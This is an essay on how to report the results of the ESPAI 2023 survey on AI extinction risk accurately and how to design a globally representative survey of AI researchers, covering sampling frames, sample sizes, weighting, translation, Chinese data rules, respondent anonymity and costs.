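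| "In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and 15% of those with working addresses responded. Of the 1,321 asked this question, half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment from AI at 5% or more. Industry researchers were under-represented, only about 4% of respondents had studied outside Asia, Europe and North America, and the results do not separate staff of frontier AI companies." | It does not give the funders or the effect of question wording, which could go in a note. | Yes |

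The second version would be justified if authors at the six venues thought like other AI researchers, but nobody has shown that they do. It is the most tempting version because it corrects the obvious exaggerations and sounds careful. Adding "surveyed" before "AI researchers" would make it accurate, though many readers would miss the word.

An assessment should also say that the median of 5% comes from 1,321 respondents, since news stories usually attribute it to all 2,778. The difference hardly affects the median, but a critic who finds the wrong number will wonder what else the writers didn't check.

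The last version may be too long for a minister's summary. In that case, the writers could use the third version and put the rest in a footnote. They shouldn't shorten the sentence by naming a broader population than the one surveyed, which is how "authors at six venues" usually becomes "experts".

From the same data, an assessment could make the broader claims that authors at these venues disagree widely about extreme risks and that a substantial minority or more consider them far from negligible. Both claims would hold even if non-response bias were fairly large. The assessment could not say whether researchers in Africa or Latin America are more or less worried than others, because the survey had too few of them. It also could not claim that the probability of catastrophe is 5%, however it qualified the sample.

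The survey date, October 2023, also belongs in every version of the claim. The United Nations says its panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, when the answers will be more than three years old. Even with a perfect sample, "AI researchers put the chance at 5%" would be misleading in the present tense, because many respondents may have changed their minds.

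## What a more representative survey would require

A survey that could describe AI researchers worldwide would need about 2,700 respondents, roughly as many as ESPAI had in 2023, but from a very different mix of places and employers. *AAPOR/WAPOR Task Force Report on Quality in Comparative Surveys* (Lyberg, Pennell and colleagues, 2021) gives advice on surveys that compare countries. It was written for household surveys, but the order of its steps also suits a survey of AI researchers: define the population, find and test the available lists, and then work out how many respondents are needed from each group.

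### Choosing a population and building a list

The organisers could define an AI researcher as anyone whose job in the past three years has mostly involved developing or studying AI methods. This would include an engineer in Shenzhen who has never published but exclude a chemist who once used machine learning on her data. No database records what people's jobs involve, so the organisers would have to invite a broad range of people and use the survey's first question to screen them. They would treat staff who train frontier models as a separate group and publish that group's results separately.

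O'Donovan and colleagues built their list from a single website, but a global survey would have to merge several lists. International databases such as OpenAlex cover papers in English, and CNKI, a large Chinese database, covers those in Chinese. Regional meetings such as the Deep Learning Indaba in Africa and Khipu in Latin America attract people who may never have published at NeurIPS. To find company staff, the researchers running the survey could use professional profiles and the contributor lists on technical papers, including those of Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. Conference organisers may not be free to share participants' addresses, but they could forward invitations.

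Merging lists creates duplicates. A person on three lists has about three times the usual chance of selection unless the team removes the extra entries. Names alone don't reliably identify duplicates, because many Chinese researchers have the same name when it is written in Latin letters.

The overlap between two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many people are on neither. Suppose a publication database lists 1,000 researchers in Africa, the Indaba's records list 600, and 200 people appear in both. The database has a third of the Indaba's participants, so it may have about a third of all researchers in Africa, which would put the total at 3,000. The two lists together contain 1,400 people, so the share of the population missing from the frame, W in the coverage formula, is 53%. The method assumes that people who publish are no more likely than others to attend the Indaba. They probably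 are more likely, in which case the true total is above 3,000.

The OECD has already tried something similar for scientists in general. *Drivers and implications of scientific open access publishing* describes a pilot that tested whether a global survey was feasible. It used a stratified random sample of corresponding authors in seven fields, which means that the team divided the authors into groups and sampled randomly from each. A later round, the OECD's *Survey of scientific authors*, also let people who were not corresponding authors take part by logging in through ORCID, a system of personal identifiers for researchers. It received over 3,000 responses from 81 countries, an average of about 37 per country, which was too few to reveal much about most countries individually.

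Snowball sampling brings in far more people. IYBSSD 2022's *The Global Survey of Scientists (Part 1)* reports 32,000 responses from 159 countries gathered this way, but warns that such a sample is not statistically representative. Nobody knows each person's chance of selection, so a survey team would have no sound basis for weighting the answers.

### How many people to invite

For a yes-or-no question, a margin of error of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence requires

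n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 385

respondents in every group that will have its own result. The 1.96 sets the confidence level, and 0.25 is the variance when opinion is evenly split, which is the worst case.

Getting 385 respondents from one group would take about 2,570 invitations at ESPAI's response rate of 15%, or about 9,000 if only 4.3% of invitations produced a usable response, as in UCL's survey. With seven groups, made up of six regions and frontier company staff, the whole survey would need about 2,700 respondents and between 18,000 and 63,000 invitations. Rewards of $50 each would cost $135,000. A commenter on Grace's forum post about ESPAI 2023 put the cost of that survey's rewards at about $138,000, so a balanced sample need not cost more in rewards than the existing one.

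Comparisons between groups are less precise than the results for each group. With 385 people in each of two regions, the difference between them has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. If 40% of researchers in one region and 45% in another say they are worried, chance could explain the gap.

Small populations need fewer respondents, because each reply covers a larger share of the group. If N is the number of eligible people, the requirement falls to

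n = 385 / (1 + 384 / N)

A narrow group, such as people who have led the training of a frontier model, might have only 500 members. A survey of that group would need 218 respondents for a margin of error of 5 points at 95% confidence. That is a response rate of 44%, about three times ESPAI's. At a 15% response rate, the survey would get 75 replies and a margin of error of about 10 points.

The same problem affects regions with few researchers. If sub-Saharan Africa's share of UCL's 165,226 authors matched its 1% share of AI papers, the list would contain about 1,650 people from the region. Inviting all of them would produce about 250 replies at ESPAI's response rate, but only 71 at UCL's. The regional meetings could help by adding people to the list, and an invitation from a familiar organisation might get more replies.

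The table compares two ways of dividing 2,310 respondents among the six regions, excluding frontier company staff. The regional shares are rough assumptions based on Stanford HAI's count of English-language papers, with a guess of 3% for Africa, including North Africa.

| Region | Assumed share of the field | Respondents in a proportional sample | Margin of error, proportional sample | Respondents with equal groups | Weight per answer with equal groups |
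|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 29% | 670 | 4 points | 385 | 1.74 |
| Rest of Asia, and Oceania | 35% | 809 | 3 points | 385 | 2.10 |
| Europe | 18% | 416 | 5 points | 385 | 1.08 |
| North America | 13% | 300 | 6 points | 385 | 0.78 |
| Africa | 3% | 69 | 12 points | 385 | 0.18 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 2% | 46 | 14 points | 385 | 0.12 |

Sampling the same number of researchers from each region gives a usable result for every region. To describe the whole field, the team then weights each region to match its true share of researchers. Weighting reduces the effective sample size from 2,310 to about 1,500, but the overall margin of error is still only 2.5 points, compared with 2 points for a proportional sample.

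Within each region, the team should also invite university and company researchers separately. Only about 10% of the industry researchers on ESPAI's list replied, so getting 100 company respondents would take about 1,000 invitations. The team should assign researchers to regions by where they work, but also ask where they grew up and studied, because the field's geographic makeup looks very different depending on which of these is used.

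### Why weighting cannot rescue a tiny group

In the design above, weighting shrinks the influence of groups that the team deliberately over-sampled. Using it to enlarge a group that barely took part is much riskier. The usual formula for the damage is

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, two of the 211 experts who gave a region were in Africa. For Africa to count for 10% of the result, each of those two would need a weight of 10.55, and each of the other 209 a weight of 0.909. The weights add up to 211 and their squares to about 395, so the effective sample size would be 211² / 395, or about 113, and the study would lose almost half its precision. The African result would still depend on two people. If one of them changed an answer from no to yes, agreement would rise by 50 percentage points in Africa and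 by five overall.

A survey can also match the population as a whole and still be wrong about a minority. Tahaei and colleagues cite British surveys, described as nationally representative, in which one agency found that 1% of Bangladeshi women smoked and another found 6%. The agencies' results for the majority population did not differ in this way. To help readers spot such problems, the organisers of an AI survey should publish how many people in each group were in the sampling frame, were invited and replied. UCL's paper does not give these figures.

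### Translation and testing

A more representative survey would need a translated questionnaire. A sampling list that included Chinese-language papers would reach people who have never published in English. Even researchers who read English papers fluently may be less sure of a phrase such as "severe disempowerment" than of technical vocabulary.

In *Translation*, Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016) recommend a team method for translating questionnaires. Two translators work independently, then compare their versions in a meeting with reviewers who know the subject and survey design. An adjudicator settles the wording, and the team tests it on people like the eventual respondents. The team also records its decisions so that later rounds can use the same text. Mohler and colleagues no longer recommend back translation, in which another translator puts the text back into the original language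 as a check.

Mohler and colleagues report that inconsistent translations of "fair" on the answer scale changed the distribution of answers in five surveys of health in China, Germany, Sweden and the United States. An AI survey that asks respondents to choose between "a little", "substantial" and "extreme" concern could have the same problem. Its organisers could reduce the risk by giving translators notes on what each key term is meant to cover, as Lyberg and colleagues advise.

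Some large surveys translate the questionnaire for every language group likely to make up at least 5% of the sample. In a proportional AI survey, this rule would leave out Spanish and Portuguese, because all of Latin America would supply 2% of respondents. If the sample were divided into equal groups, the region would supply 14%, and Spanish speakers would almost certainly reach the 5% threshold. The rule therefore works better after the team has decided how to divide the sample.

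The team could also measure the effect of language by randomly assigning bilingual respondents in China to the English or the Chinese version. Any large difference in their answers would come from the wording. With 385 people, the comparison could detect only gaps of about 10 points or more, but that would be enough to catch a serious mistranslation.

Before the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues tested new questions in interviews with AI researchers and students. A global survey would need similar interviews in each language and region, early enough to change the questionnaire. Accurate translation into Swahili, for example, would not fix a list of risks that omitted the one researchers in Nairobi considered most important.

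### Local partners and payment

Cross-country surveys of scientists suggest how many people this work takes. In *Religion Among Scientists in International Context*, Ecklund, Johnson and colleagues surveyed biologists and physicists in France, Hong Kong, India, Italy, Taiwan, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. They built a sampling frame of just over 61,000 people and surveyed about 22,500, with a team of more than a hundred that included students and subcontractors, according to Times Higher Education.

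Mainland China was not among the eight regions. It is also missing from another survey of scientists, which covered 16 countries, because attempts to run the web questionnaire there failed. An AI survey without China would leave out the largest national group of authors, so the organisers would need a Chinese partner from the start.

Partners can also obtain local ethics approval, check addresses and send invitations under a name that people recognise. Name recognition may help explain the high share of British respondents in UCL's survey. But a partner's reputation could put off some people and attract others, so the team should test different senders on small random groups before the main mailing.

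ESPAI's organisers found it harder to pay people in some countries than in others. Local partners could pay in local currency or offer phone credit. The same dollar amount is also a stronger incentive in some places, since $50 buys much more in Accra than in San Francisco. The team should record what it offered each person so that analysts can check whether the reward affected who replied.

Large rewards may not always be necessary. *Open access in low- and middle-income countries* reports a survey of researchers who belonged to AuthorAID, a support network, and offered a prize draw for three $50 vouchers. The survey had 507 respondents and a response rate of 17%, slightly above ESPAI's. However, the subject was less contentious and the members already knew the organisation, so an unknown team might not do as well with the same prizes.

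### Chinese rules on surveys and data

China's statistics bureau issued rules in 2004 that bar foreign organisations from carrying out surveys in the country directly. These organisations must use a licensed Chinese agency, and social surveys need official approval in advance. Foreign teams have so far emailed AI researchers in China directly. A university might accept the legal uncertainty of this approach, but a UN-backed survey could hardly do so.

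Sending the answers abroad raises a separate problem, because China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 restricts exports of personal data and generally requires a person's separate consent. Under rules from March 2024, an organisation that exports non-sensitive data on fewer than 100,000 people a year does not need an official security assessment or a standard contract. A survey of a few hundred researchers would be far below that limit, but this exemption would not cover their payment details if these included financial account details, which the law treats as sensitive. The simplest solution would be for the Chinese partner to keep names and payment details and send only anonymous answers abroad.

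The approval requirement is the more serious obstacle because it gives officials a say in the questions. If officials removed a question, the organisers should report it as missing for China. Substituting a milder question would produce a figure that misleadingly appears comparable with those from other countries.

### Protecting company staff

Employees of frontier companies may fear exposure, so a survey has to confirm where they work without recording who they are. One solution is to divide the task between two organisations. The first checks each person's employment and gives them a single-use code. The second runs the survey and sees the codes but not the names. Neither can link a name to an answer unless they cooperate, so they should be in different countries or at least under separate management.

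A survey could use ORCID logins, as the OECD did, to check the identity of people who publish. Respondents would then have confidentiality, which is weaker than anonymity, and staff who have never published may not have an ORCID account.

Published tables can also identify people. If a company has only one female team leader in Zurich, a table that breaks down answers by employer, sex, rank and city reveals hers. The survey team could release only the combined result for all frontier companies and suppress any category with fewer than ten people.

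For the most sensitive questions, respondents could toss a coin in private, then say "yes" if it lands heads and answer truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell what an individual "yes" means, but researchers can still estimate the true share. If 70% of all answers are "yes", about 50 points come from people who got heads and the other 20 from the half who answered truthfully, so the true share is about 40%. When opinion is evenly split, this method needs three times as many respondents as a direct question to reach the same margin of error, or about 1,150 instead of 385, which may be more people than the group contains.

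### Following up people who do not reply

Even a perfect list leaves the survey open to non-response bias. ESPAI's check compared only public profiles. A better check is to draw a small random sample of non-respondents and try much harder to get answers from them, with a phone call from a local partner, a questionnaire of two or three questions and a larger reward.

Suppose the team invites 2,570 people in a region and 385 reply, of whom 47% give at least a 10% chance of some catastrophe. The team then picks 200 of the 2,185 non-respondents at random and persuades 100 to answer. If 35% of these give at least a 10% chance, the combined estimate is

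0.15 × 47% + 0.85 × 35% ≈ 37%

The margin of error rises from 5 points to about 8 because the result depends heavily on the 100 late replies. But the original margin did not account for the 85% who had not replied. Some uncertainty remains because half of the follow-up sample still did not answer, and they represent about 43% of everyone invited.

At $100 a person, the follow-up would cost $10,000 per group, or $70,000 for all seven. If the budget allowed only one improvement to an existing survey such as ESPAI, the follow-up would probably be the best choice, because the size of the survey's non-response bias is unknown and could change its most quoted figure.

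The commenter on Grace's post suggested something similar, inviting a random 4,000 people and paying each respondent $100. If 35% replied, the rewards would cost $140,000, about the same as ESPAI's, and the margin of error would rise only from 1.9 to 2.6 points. That would be a good bargain if the higher payment worked, but Dreksler and colleagues offered most people $50 and got replies from only 6%, so nobody can be confident that $100 would bring in 35%.

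### Cost and speed

Translators, partners, programmers and the people who build the list could easily cost more than the rewards, and the first round would be the most expensive. Spending less on them would be a false economy. Mohler and colleagues point out that translation is cheap compared with the rest of a multi-country study, but mistakes in it can be very costly.

A stronger objection is that careful surveys can be slow. The OECD closed its survey in January 2022 and planned to publish the results in 2024. Opinions about AI can change a lot in that time. Grace and colleagues found that the expected date of HLMI moved 13 years earlier between their 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were about fourteen months apart. A careful survey published after two years could therefore be less useful than a skewed one published within two months.

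The organisers would not have to repeat the slowest tasks for every survey. Once they have built the list, translated ten core questions and signed agreements with partners, they could survey a random quarter of the sample every three months. Each group would have about 96 respondents a quarter, with a margin of error of 10 points, and 385 over the year. The quarterly results would show a sudden change in opinion quickly, and the combined annual results would be precise for each region.

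Such a schedule would suit an assessment that publishes often. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested that the panel's working groups issue a report, a six-month update, and special reports on urgent topics. Since the UN panel only synthesises existing research, another body would probably have to run the survey.

### Breadth and expertise

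Widening the list brings in people who know less about the most advanced systems, such as junior engineers who adapt existing models. A critic could reasonably ask why a government should consider their views on loss of control. A government should probably give their views little weight when forecasting what the next generation of models will do.

A wider sample would still include the specialists. ESPAI's list was about 13% as long as UCL's. If authors at the leading venues made up that share of the wider population, a proportional sample of 2,310 would include about 300 of them, enough to report their views separately with a margin of error of 6 points. Readers who trust only those authors could use that result, and others could compare it with the results for everyone else, which a survey restricted to the leading venues does not allow.

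It is also unclear which kind of expertise matters. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, who knew less about AI but had a better record of prediction. Someone who installs AI systems in Kenyan hospitals may be a poor judge of extinction risk and of the next training run, but a very good judge of how these systems fail in use.

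The questionnaire should record what work respondents have done, such as training a large model, testing one for dangerous abilities or deploying one in a public service. Everyone should answer the core questions about concern over AI risk so that all groups can be compared, but only people with the relevant experience need to answer the technical questions.

### Government influence

Many researchers work for government institutes or depend on public grants. Some may give the answers their government prefers, especially on regulation or military use. A government could also try to fill its country's places in the sample with people it trusts to give those answers.

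Selecting respondents at random from a list compiled under published rules makes the second problem much harder to cause, because no ministry chooses who takes part. The organisers should publish the questions before the survey begins and never share individual answers with governments. These measures do less to reduce self-censorship. The coin method could help if respondents trust it, and a gap between answers given with and without it would be evidence that fear affects the results.

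Morse and colleagues proposed that the main expert committee of the UN panel exclude people with current ties to government or industry, and consult companies through a separate council. The same rule would suit the group that designs a survey. It could not apply to the respondents, because excluding government and company employees would remove many of the people whose views the survey is meant to measure. A company council could help reach company staff, but it should have no power over the questions.

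### Cheaper options

The full design is worth its cost only if a government needs precise results for every group. The table shows three smaller versions, with rewards of $50 per person and no follow-up with people who don't respond. The booster adds respondents in Africa, Latin America and frontier companies to an existing survey of authors.

| Design | Respondents | Rewards | What it could show |
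|---|---|---|---|
| Full survey of seven groups | 2,695 | $135,000 | Each group's views within 5 points |
| Reduced survey of seven groups | 679 | $34,000 | Each group's views within 10 points |
| Booster for three groups | 1,155 | $58,000 | Views of the three groups within 5 points |
| Panel with 40 places per group | 280 | $14,000 | Reasons and the range of views, but no reliable percentages |

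The reduced survey, with only 97 respondents per group, would still be useful. It could show whether 20% or 50% of African researchers are concerned about extinction, and nobody currently has even that rough a figure. It would not reliably detect small differences between groups, because the gap between any two would have a margin of error of 14 points.

A booster sample makes use of work already done, but it doesn't fix the original survey's other problems. Adding 385 African researchers to ESPAI would not correct its shortage of industry researchers or bring in Chinese authors who publish only in China. The booster would also have to run at the same time as the main survey, or a change in opinion between the two could look like a regional difference.

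Regional surveys with a shared set of questions would divide the cost and control among several organizations. The Indaba, Khipu and a Chinese institute could each survey their own communities, include ten identical questions and add others of local interest. Afrobarometer and the Asian Barometer, which survey the general public, already work region by region. Each team might define researchers differently or recruit in its own way, so the teams would have to agree on the population, dates and sampling method as well as the wording.

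A panel with quotas is the quickest option, although its percentages would not apply to any wider group. It may be most useful as a first step, in which its members could identify the risks that a questionnaire written in California or London leaves out. The reduced survey could then measure how many researchers share their concerns.
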